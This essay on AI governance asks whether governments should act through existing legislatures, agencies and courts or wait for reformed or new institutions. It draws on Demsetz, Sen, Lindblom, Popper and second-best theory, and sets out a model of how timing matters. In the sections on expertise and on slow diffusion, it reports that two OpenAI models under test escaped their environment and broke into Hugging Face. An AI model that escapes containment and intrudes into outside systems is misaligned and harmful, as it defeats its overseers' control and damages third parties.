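# Governing AI through existing flawed institutions rather than waiting for reformed ones

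## The choice between existing, reformed and new institutions

AI governance covers the laws, official powers and private commitments that shape how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate about it is over what the rules should require, but some is over who should make and enforce them. Legislatures, regulatory agencies, courts and corporate law already have legal power over AI companies, and all of them have faults that are much older than AI. Some people think governments should act through these institutions now, despite their faults. Others think the faults are serious enough that governments should first reform the institutions or build new ones with AI in mind.

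Most of the examples in this dispute are American because most frontier developers are. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single such model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known frontier developers. Lawmakers need a more precise criterion, and New York's chose size. Their statute covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

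### What an institution is, and what makes one strong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* notes that people use "institution" loosely, for conventions, rules, rituals and organisations. Economists have tried to define it more precisely. In *Institutions*, the economic historian Douglass North (1991) defined institutions as constraints that people devise to structure their dealings with one another, some formal (constitutions, property rights) and some informal (customs, taboos). He distinguished these rules from the organisations that operate under them, such as firms, trade unions and political parties. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, preferred "systems of established and prevalent social rules that structure social interactions", and counted organisations as institutions.

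The broader usage of "institution", which covers branches of law as well as agencies, is more convenient for AI because both can govern a developer. An existing institution here is a body or branch of law that already operates with legal powers. A new institution is a body that governments create to govern AI, with its own staff and usually its own statute or treaty.

By Hodgson's definition, a law that everyone ignores is not a rule, because a law becomes a rule only when enforcement has made compliance customary. Powers can survive a period of disuse, but they may lapse if nobody exercises them often enough. A count of the statutes that could apply to AI will therefore overstate how much they govern it in practice.

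An institution's strength can be split into its mandate, authority and capacity. Its mandate is the job that the law or a superior has given it. Its authority is what it may lawfully compel other people to do. Its capacity is what its staff, money and knowledge allow it to do in practice. An institution can lack any one of these while having the others. A police force may have the right to tow abandoned cars and a truck to do it with, but lack a mandate because no unit has the job of looking for them. A residents' association whose members have asked it to keep the street quiet may own a good sound meter, but it has no authority to make anyone turn the music down. A town's only food inspector may have the duty to inspect nine hundred kitchens and the power to close any of them, but will miss most rat infestations for lack of capacity.

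The AI Office of the European Union, the unit of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has a clear mandate and considerable authority, but its team is small for the task. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, may demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026). McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the Office was gaining 38 people to monitor AI companies, including the American and Chinese giants. An earlier study by the organisation Pour Demain had found the Office's projected staff and budget apparently inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for the supervision of general-purpose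 models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The 38 are in addition to existing staff, so the difference between the two figures is not the exact shortfall.

### How an American rule comes about

A binding national rule in the United States usually begins with a statute. The House and Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Statutes tend to be general, so Congress often leaves the detail to an agency. The agency publishes a draft rule, invites public comments, answers the significant ones, and issues a final rule with the force of law.

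Companies that dislike a rule can sue. The court will then ask whether the agency followed the procedure, whether its reasons are sound, and whether the statute gave it the power to make the rule. If the court finds a defect, it can strike the rule down, and the agency may have to start again. States make their own laws and rules by broadly similar steps, and these apply unless federal law displaces them (preemption).

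### The usual faults

Deadlock arises at the first of these steps. Either chamber can stop a bill alone, and in the Senate a minority can too, because most bills need sixty votes to end debate. A bill can fail even if every faction wants AI regulation, since each may prefer the status quo to its rivals' version. A large number of bills is therefore poor evidence that a law is near. By September 2026 members of both chambers had introduced dozens, some to regulate the AI industry and some to help it grow, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

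Institutions are slow even after they have decided to act. Rules go through drafting, comment and litigation, each of which exists to protect someone from a careless rule. Preparing to apply the rules also takes time. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. These requirements were to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay tied to the readiness of technical standards and arrangements for checking compliance. The resulting amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that other laws already regulate, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

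When a technology changes quickly, slow institutions face what scholars call the pacing problem, in which technology moves faster than law. The AI Act is again an example. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal had no provisions for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The duties on companies that provide such models took effect in August 2025, with the Commission's power to enforce them starting a year later.

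AI is changing quickly, and lawmakers do not know where it is going. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the result as an evidence dilemma, in which responding early may entrench bad policy and responding late may leave society exposed. One answer is mandatory transparency, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) endorses as the starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. A duty to publish safety practices and report accidents goes out of date more slowly than a duty to use a particular test. But it also demands less of developers, and someone still has to read the disclosures and decide what to do about them.

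That takes expertise, which governments often lack. Companies can pay engineers more than a civil service can, and they hold the models, the test results and the records of what went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

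Regulators who lack expertise are easier to capture, meaning that they come to serve the companies they regulate. This can happen without bribery. A firm with billions at stake will send lawyers to every hearing, while members of the public each have too little to gain from a stricter rule to attend. Officials come to rely on the firm for their facts, and some hope to work there later. California knowingly took this risk with its frontier AI law. As the Carnegie Endowment explains, the law lets developers, who hold much of the relevant expertise, design their own safety practices, and gives public bodies the power to verify what developers claim. If those bodies cannot understand the evidence, the law relies on trust in the developers alone.

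Political control comes from elected leaders, who appoint the heads of agencies, influence their budgets and may dismiss officials who displease them. Voters hold agencies to account through these powers, but the powers become a defect when a case against a particular company opens or closes according to the company's standing with the president, or when a new administration drops a programme that needed ten years to work. Congress designed independent agencies partly to limit such control, with statutes that protected their heads from dismissal at the president's will. The split into mandate, authority and capacity does not account for capture or political control, because an agency may have all three in full and still decline to act.

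Fragmentation is the last of the usual faults. Legislatures assign powers by sector or territory, and a general-purpose model fits neither division. Several bodies may then claim the same case, or each may assume that it belongs to another. In the EU, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but enforcement against high-risk systems depends largely on regulators in the 27 member states. Gao reports that only eight states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

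### Four options

Governments that want to act on AI can use an institution as it stands, repurpose it, reform it or build a new one. An example of the first is a court that applies the same negligence law to a chatbot's maker as it would to the maker of a faulty ladder. Repurposing means using a power or body for a problem it wasn't created to address. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over its AI tool, Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the network. It relied on the Digital Services Act, a law about online platforms. This could count as ordinary use, because the images appeared on a platform, or as repurposing, because the concern was an AI tool that made them.

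Reform changes an institution's mandate, powers, procedure, staff or budget. Building means creating a separate body, such as a national AI regulator or an international agency. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts approaches to global governance in nearly the same way. Some scholars would apply existing international law and organisations to AI because they think the general principles already cover it. Others would adapt them, for instance by giving the G20 a coordinating committee on AI. The rest would create new bodies, with or without an older one as a model. The review also has a category with no counterpart among the four options, in which states regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad. It focuses mainly on new bodies and counts forty-nine proposals for them, but it warns that current trends often push states towards extending or adapting the institutions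 they have.

Actual cases usually combine these options. On its web page *AI Act*, the European Commission justifies the Act on the ground that existing legislation gives some protection but not enough, a criticism of the laws that doesn't imply any fault in the lawmakers. The EU's ordinary legislature passed the new statute and has since amended it. The AI Office is new and has its own staff and task, but the powers it exercises belong to the Commission, which is decades old. National regulators, some old and some new, do much of the remaining work. The EU can therefore be cited as evidence for both new and old institutions.

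North's theory would predict such mixtures. He held that rules and organisations develop in response to one another, so institutional change is overwhelmingly incremental and path dependent, meaning that early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. A new AI agency would still need a legislature to fund it, courts to uphold its orders, and staff, many of whom would come from older agencies. The practical choice is usually how much to add to existing institutions and how soon.

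### Two meanings of "waiting"

Reforming institutions or building new ones takes time, and people who say that society should wait for better institutions may mean either of two things. They may mean that governments should leave AI ungoverned until a competent regulator exists, so that companies carry on as before, or that companies should stop or slow their most advanced work until the regulator is ready. Someone who thinks Congress is incapable of regulating AI could draw either conclusion.

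Waiting for better institutions means either leaving AI ungoverned or holding it back in the meantime. Leaving it ungoverned exposes the public to whatever goes wrong in the interval, and the important decisions may be made before a regulator is in place. Holding AI back delays its benefits and requires enforcement, since a company that stops alone loses its lead to competitors. A dependable halt would need a law, inspectors and penalties, which only existing institutions can supply until better ones exist. Holding AI back is therefore also a form of governing through existing institutions, and a demanding one. Advocates of a halt might answer that a ban is easier to administer than a judgement about whether a given model is safe. They may well be right, but they would still be relying on flawed institutions, only for a task those institutions are more likely to manage.

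### The position in December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI. Its members have grown more willing to regulate, but legislation may take time (McDaniel, 2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but see a chance of a federal standard. Binding rules come from the states and from Europe. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, the last of which takes effect in 2027. The EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The White House has relied on voluntary commitments.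 In September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

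## Judging flawed institutions against real alternatives

The faults of Congress or the EU's AI Office are a reason to bypass them only if some available alternative would do better. This is easy to forget, and it doesn't settle how to compare the alternatives. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether the comparison requires knowing what an ideal institution would look like, and about whether a step towards the ideal is always an improvement.

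### The nirvana fallacy

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz complained that policy economics tended to compare "an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement". He called this the nirvana approach and recommended comparing real arrangements with one another, in a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021). Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* notes that he was criticizing his fellow economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued that markets invest too little in research because inventors cannot collect the full value of their discoveries, and that governments or other bodies should therefore pay for some of it. Demsetz replied that the shortfall alone did not justify the remedy, because a government that funds research will also make mistakes, and someone has to show that they are smaller than the market's.

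Demsetz thought the nirvana approach led people into three fallacies, which the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) lists by name. "The grass is always greener" is the assumption that a replacement will work well because the present arrangement works badly. For example, someone might infer from Congress's ignorance that a new AI agency would be well informed. The "free lunch" fallacy is ignoring what people give up to get the replacement, including the years before it is ready. "People could be different" is the mistake of blaming an institution for human behaviour that would continue under any successor. If officials leave a trade ministry for better-paid jobs at AI companies, they will probably leave an AI ministry as well.

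Demsetz made the error himself. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, points out that his 1967 article on property rights claimed to compare institutions but analysed only one. Defenders of existing institutions can make the same mistake about AI. They may compare a new agency, with its likely early problems, to an idealised court system in which cases end promptly and judges understand the technical evidence. Demsetz's argument therefore applies to both sides, and each must name its alternative and say what it would cost and when it would start work.

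### Ranking without an ideal

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, made a related case in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He criticised a tradition that begins by describing a perfectly just society, and whose best-known modern member is John Rawls. As *Sen's Modest Justice* explains, Sen wanted theories that compare the reforms people can actually choose. He held that this doesn't require a description of perfect justice, just as a person can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing that Everest is the tallest. Nor would such a description be enough, because options can differ from the ideal in several ways, and an option that is more like the ideal may not be better. Someone who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, though the mixture is more like red.

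Legislators could likewise judge that a duty to report AI accidents is better than no duty, without having agreed on the ideal regulator. They would still need a standard for the comparison, such as how much delay they would accept for how much safety, because policies can rarely be ranked on a single scale the way mountains can be ranked by height.

### Muddling through and piecemeal engineering

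The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought officials could not identify the ideal policy for any complex problem, because nobody has the information and people disagree about the values. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), he imagined an administrator using the textbook method, which he called the "root" method, to make policy on inflation. She would have to list every relevant value in order of importance, from full employment to the protection of small savings. She would then have to set out every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices, and choose the one that achieved the most value overall.

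He thought that administrators actually use a "branch" method, or muddling through. The administrator picks a fairly simple goal, such as stable prices, and disregards most others. She considers a few policies that differ only slightly from the current one, so she only has to study the differences. If two policies would serve five of her goals equally well, she only has to decide whether a little more of a sixth is worth a little less of a seventh, and she often discovers what she values by choosing. She relies more on experience of similar steps than on theory. After she chooses, she watches what happens and repeats the process.

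University of Utah's *Muddling Through* describes a method in which a policy counts as good if the people concerned agree on it, even if their reasons differ. Lindblom's example was old-age insurance, which liberals in Congress wanted to expand to strengthen federal welfare and conservatives wanted to expand to weaken union demands for private pensions.

This method neglects important consequences by design. Lindblom relied on other agencies and interest groups to act as watchdogs for whatever one agency ignored, but he admitted that some interests have weak watchdogs or none. This gap is serious for AI because the people whom a future model might harm have no trade association. In a later article, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), he accepted the complaint that too many participants in American politics can veto a change. He thought the remedy was to alter the rules on vetoes, and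 he compared critics who would discard the whole system to a motorist who sells his car because it has a flat tyre.

Lindblom's criticism of the root method has held up better than his alternative, muddling through. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that research since 1959 has strengthened the evidence that individual thinking is limited and that preferences conflict. Muddling through has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but its components, such as searching near the present position and adjusting repeatedly, are widely used in fields like computer science, often alongside the formal optimisation that Lindblom thought impractical.

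The philosopher Karl Popper had already defended gradual change in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His "piecemeal" engineer looks for the worst present evils and changes one institution at a time to reduce them, comparing the predicted result with what happens. Popper opposed the utopian engineer, who rebuilds a whole society to match a blueprint. Someone who changes everything at once cannot tell which change caused which effect.

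Popper's method is a kind of experiment, so it needs a stated aim against which a result could count as a failure. Lindblom's administrator can proceed when her colleagues agree on a policy but not on its purpose. Popper's method also allows larger steps. His examples included health insurance and arbitration courts, which can be large undertakings, whereas Lindblom's administrator stays close to current policy. A new AI regulator with a single task and a measure of success could count as Popper's piecemeal engineering, but it would be too large a step for Lindblom's muddling through.

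### The theorem of the second best

Both methods assume that people can recognise an improvement. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 why this can be hard. Suppose an ideal outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot hold. By their theorem of the second best, it is then generally no longer best to meet the others, and meeting more of them can make things worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appeals to second-best options in the ordinary sense, meaning the best ones available, when he discusses how to govern AI companies.

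Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, illustrates this with a small country that makes one good and imports two others. In a numerical version, the country grows 100 tonnes of wheat and can trade each tonne abroad for a crate of either cheese or wine. Households spend a third of their income on each good, the government returns any tariff revenue to them, and their welfare is the product of the three quantities they consume.

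| Tariff on cheese | Tariff on wine | Wheat | Cheese | Wine | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 37,037 |
| 0% | 100% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 32,000 |
| 33.3% | 100% | 44.4 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 32,922 |
| 100% | 100% | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 31,250 |

The ideal is to have no tariffs. But if a treaty fixes the wine tariff at 100 percent, a government that abolishes a 33.3 percent tariff on cheese will meet one more of the ideal conditions and leave its people worse off. The wine tariff has already shifted their spending from wine to cheese and a third good, and cheaper cheese shifts it further from wine. A cheese tariff of 100 percent would be worse than none, so the theorem doesn't justify tariffs in general. The best tariff also depends on people's habits. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if people mainly ate cheese with wine, the best policy would be to subsidise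 cheese.

Partial regulation of AI can go wrong in the same way, because a rule that covers some developers changes the behaviour of those it doesn't cover. But partial reform of institutions can go wrong too. A reformer might abolish an agency's public comment period to speed up its decisions. If companies have captured the agency, the delay may have been protecting the public, and a faster agency would serve the companies sooner.

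Lipsey accepts that the theorem has no force where two parts of an economy do not affect each other, although he knows of few demonstrated cases. Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, extends it beyond economics to the choice of moral and political principles. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, replies that the theorem does not refute the general advice to get close to an ideal. If several things are each good in themselves, and more of each is always better, people should still get as much of them as they can. For AI, the safer partial measures are therefore probably those with few side effects. Requiring one developer to guard its models against theft will not make another's easier to steal, but a rule that makes a developer lose customers will send them elsewhere.

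The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that a government that cannot predict a policy's side effects should follow the ideal rule wherever it can. He reasoned that harm grows faster the further policy departs from the ideal, so a wrong guess does more harm than a right guess does good. Lipsey (2012) rejects this conclusion in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, and an example in his earlier article shows that the assumption about harm fails for some tariffs. Lipsey thinks there is no general rule for partial improvements. He recommends judging each measure in its context, preferably against a narrow objective whose results someone can check, such as cutting a pollutant by a given amount at the least cost.

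### The case for an ideal

Rawls gave the classic defence of starting from the ideal in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He distinguished ideal theory, which assumes favourable conditions and citizens who comply with just rules, from non-ideal theory, which deals with injustice and misfortune. He put ideal theory first because it gives non-ideal theory its aim. The philosopher A. John Simmons used this to answer Sen in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). A climber who only wants to be as high as possible today need only compare the heights of two mountains, but one heading for Everest may do better to choose the lower of the two if the route runs over it. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) gives a hard case in which a more just society is attainable only if one generation makes sacrifices for its successors. Comparing immediate results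 would always count against the sacrifice.

The same could be true of AI. A voluntary code might prevent more accidents next year than a small licensing office would, but only the office would train inspectors who could later enforce a stricter law.

Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), accepted that an ideal could in principle guide reform but doubted that people could know enough about it. If every improvement led towards the best society, reformers could keep making improvements and would not need an ideal. They need one only when a nearby improvement may lead away from it, which forces them to choose between the two. But people understand arrangements close to their own much better than distant ones. Reformers who give up the nearby improvement therefore accept an injustice now for the sake of an ideal they have probably misdescribed.

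Gaus's argument seems strong against detailed blueprints for AI governance, since nobody knows what models a regulator will face in ten years. It is weaker against modest aims, such as having staff who can test a model and a legal right to examine it, which would be useful to almost any future regulator.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

According to the Harding University lecture notes *Incrementalism and Implementation*, Lindblom claimed that a series of small changes avoids serious lasting mistakes. This is plausible when officials notice an error soon and can reverse it, as they could with a badly chosen reporting deadline. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers from training that make the model work, cannot recall the copies. Small steps can also be too small. If one release of a dangerous model is enough to cause a disaster, a rule that stops half of the releases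 may only postpone it.

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror raised a different objection in *Muddling Through, "Science" or Inertia?* (1964). He argued that small changes are enough only if present policy is producing satisfactory results and both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. Armies that improve a little each year end up well prepared for the previous war. He also distrusted agreement as a test of policy, because ignorant people in unfamiliar conditions may agree on a catastrophe. AI clearly fails the condition that the problem stay much the same. Whether present policy is satisfactory is in dispute, and people who think it is see less need for any change.

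Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* argues in reply that small steps need not be slow or conservative. A legislature that amended its AI law every six months could change it a great deal in three years. This answers Dror better than it answers the worry about irreversible mistakes. Neither objection is specific to existing institutions, because an old legislature can take a drastic step, such as banning the publication of certain model weights, and a new agency may be timid.

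### A licence for the careful

Suppose a legislature requires a licence for any AI model that its developer has found capable of helping with serious cyberattacks. A developer that tests its models thoroughly and finds this capability needs a licence, while a rival that never runs the tests does not.

Suppose the careful developer has 6 million customers, who carry out 10 serious attacks a year per million, and the rival has 4 million, who carry out 50 per million. That makes 260 attacks a year. The licence halves the careful developer's rate, which would cut the total to 230 if nobody switched. But it also delays the developer's products. If 2 million customers leave for the rival and behave like its other customers, the total rises to 320. However closely the law resembles a full licensing system, it does more harm than good once about 670,000 people, or 11 percent of the careful developer's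 customers, have switched.

Demsetz would ask what else the legislature could do. A small amendment requiring every developer to run the tests would remove the main defect. If the rival's allies can block it, the choice may be between the weak law, no law, and an agency that opens in four years. Legislators could rank these options by the attacks they expect under each, as Sen recommends, without settling on an ideal. Simmons would object that the ranking leaves out what each option would lead to later. The weak law might give a licensing office experience it would need under a better law. It might also lead the careful developer to stop testing, which would leave everyone knowing less than before.

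Lindblom's test of agreement would be misleading here, since the rival has a strong reason to support a law that burdens only its competitor. Popper's method is more useful. The legislature could state in advance that the law will have failed if more than 11 percent of customers switch, and set a date for checking. That would work well if the only damage before then were attacks from which the victims could recover. But if the rival spent its new revenue on a more powerful model and published the weights, the legislature could not undo the release by amending the law.

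## The argument from lack of time

A weak law today can be worth more than a good agency that opens in four years, if four years is too long to wait. Much of the case for governing AI through existing institutions rests on this point. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. The window is short. (The window is the time left in which governance can still change how AI turns out.)
2. Reforming institutions or building new ones would take longer than the window, or use up much of it.
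3. Existing institutions can do real good now.
4. Using them does not block better ones.

If all four premises hold, governments should act through existing institutions now, and build better ones meanwhile if they can. The first two premises aren't enough to support that conclusion, because if premise 3 is false, they show only that society is in trouble. Premise 4 matters less as the window gets shorter, since a stopgap does little harm by delaying a successor that would have come too late anyway.

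Premise 2 depends on how long new institutions take to set up, which the next section measures. The sections on agencies, legislatures, courts, corporate law, wartime agencies and the pandemic test premise 3. The section on stopgaps and later reform tests premise 4.

People often assert the first two premises together. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), compared AI and politics to Tolkien's hobbits and Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. He thought that another year or two of the current trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", whereas Congress can take several years to act. He granted that governments are often slow for good reasons, because their powers are dangerous when used hastily.

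Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the same mismatch as a reason for not focusing on institutional reform. A reader had suggested that prediction markets, charter cities and better voting systems might help society make wiser decisions about AI, but conceded that they could take decades to mature. Karnofsky thought such work worthwhile but agreed that the timelines might not match. He also doubted that anyone could predict the long-run effects of a general reform such as a new voting system. He preferred to work out which specific measures would most reduce the risks from AI, then look for institutional changes that would help the world adopt them. This approach would probably allow a narrow reform, such as a law letting an agency pay AI engineers the market rate, but not a general one such as proportional representation.

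### The pace of AI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks progress by estimating how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. The estimate was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours by spring 2026, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). That is more than a thousandfold increase in about four years. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

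Newer evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and "perplexity" is the same measure on another scale. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's figures for 13 models since 2022, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast.

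The figure of seven could be as low as four or as high as ten, depending on how the lines are fitted, and two broad indexes of model capabilities show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, and that using them better can raise a model's test scores while its loss barely moves.

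The steep fall in loss may also reflect a one-time catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model that it finished around March 2026 then put two years of research to use at once. Loss was already a poor guide to progress before then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although OpenAI's models improved greatly through later stages of training. A steep fall in loss therefore need not mean a steep rise in ability.

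Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study whether AI is speeding up its research. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the speedup to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the findings properly.

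Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the experiments don't speed up, labour's contribution must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, so she settles on roughly ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally. If each better model then speeds up work on the next, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

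That last step depends on compounding, and the record so far may not show any. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separates companies' scores on an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement doubled only once, and Anthropic may just have made the same change later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but one of its four measures, based on a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration.

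AI also still does badly at research without human direction. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents now make progress on narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, but it describes a more open-ended test as well. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results.

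These failures count against forecasts in which AI soon takes over research completely. They are compatible with METR's finding about Anthropic, because an assistant that can't choose a good question may still greatly speed up the work of a person who can. The evidence makes a window of a few years a serious possibility but doesn't establish it. That possibility is reason enough not to rely on a regulator that opens in 2031.

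### Slow diffusion

These measurements all concern what AI can do in a laboratory or a test. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects on society will take decades, because people and organisations have to change before they can make much use of a new ability. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned buildings and work around it. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic model still has to settle who is liable for its mistakes and retrain its staff.

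If they are right, legislators have a long time to address harms that arrive through widespread use, such as unfair hiring software or mass unemployment, and could correct their rules as these problems develop. The argument is weaker for harms that need only one user. A criminal group that obtains a model capable of breaking into hospital networks does not have to wait for hospitals to adopt AI, and neither does a model that escapes from its developer. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing. Slow adoption can make such harms worse if attackers take up the new tools before defenders do.

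There are therefore several windows, and premise 1 is much more plausible for some than for others. A government might reasonably spend ten years designing an agency to oversee AI in hiring while relying on its existing powers against cyberattacks.

### A model of timing

A small model shows how the four premises interact. Its numbers are invented for illustration, so only the comparisons between them are of interest.

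Suppose the window has the same chance of closing in every year that it is still open, and lasts T years on average. (Statisticians call this an exponential distribution.) Existing institutions can start at once and govern with quality e. A new institution governs with quality n, but only after a lead time of L years. A quality of 1 is as good as governance could be, 0 is no better than no governance, and a negative number means that governance does harm. The score is quality multiplied by the number of years in force before the window closes. Three strategies have these expected scores:

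- Existing institutions only: eT
- New institution only: nT·exp(−L/T)
- Existing institutions first, then the new one after an added delay of d years: eT(1 − exp(−(L+d)/T)) + nT·exp(−(L+d)/T)

The term exp(−L/T) is the chance that the window is still open when the new institution starts work. If it is, the expected time remaining is still T, because the chance of closing never changes. In the third strategy, d stands for the possibility that stopgaps slow reform, for instance by making legislators think they have dealt with the problem.

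Let T be 5 years, L 4 years, d 1 year, e 0.3 and n 0.8. Existing institutions alone then score 1.50. A new institution alone scores 1.80 because it is so much better, even though it has only a 45 percent chance of opening in time. Acting first and building afterwards scores 2.42, higher than either. Acting first would score lower than building alone only if it delayed the new institution by more than about 6.6 years.

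Premise 3 matters more than this comfortable margin suggests. If existing institutions do slight harm (e = −0.1), acting first scores 1.16, less than building alone, and it would score less even without any delay. With a one-year delay, acting first is worthwhile only if existing institutions have a quality of at least 0.10, about an eighth of the new institution's. A badly captured agency could fail to meet even that low standard.

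People who disagree about premise 1 can use their own value for T. The table keeps the other numbers unchanged, with e at 0.3.

| Average window | Existing only | New only | Existing first | Added delay at which acting first loses to building alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.68 | None |
| 5 years | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.42 | 6.6 years |
| 20 years | 6.00 | 13.10 | 13.79 | 2.9 years |

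With an average window of two years, a new institution will probably come too late, and acting first would not be a mistake however long it delayed that institution. The same is true for any average below about 4.1 years. With an average of twenty years, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, acting first is still the best strategy, but it scores only about 5 percent higher than building alone, and a three-year delay to the new institution would cancel the gain. Someone who expects a long window should therefore care less about whether governments act this year and more about whether their actions delay better institutions.

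### When most of the risk comes late

The model gives a year of good governance now the same weight as a year later on. Many people think the worst dangers will come from systems more powerful than today's, which would make governance in 2027 less important than governance in 2035.

The consequences depend on what "late" means. Suppose all that matters is which institution is in charge on the day the window closes, because that is when someone makes the irreversible mistake. The expected quality on that day is 0.30 for existing institutions, 0.36 for the new one alone and 0.48 for acting first. These are the earlier scores divided by five, so the ranking stays the same. In this model the window is as likely to close next month as in any later month, so a government with nothing in place until 2030 is taking a large risk.

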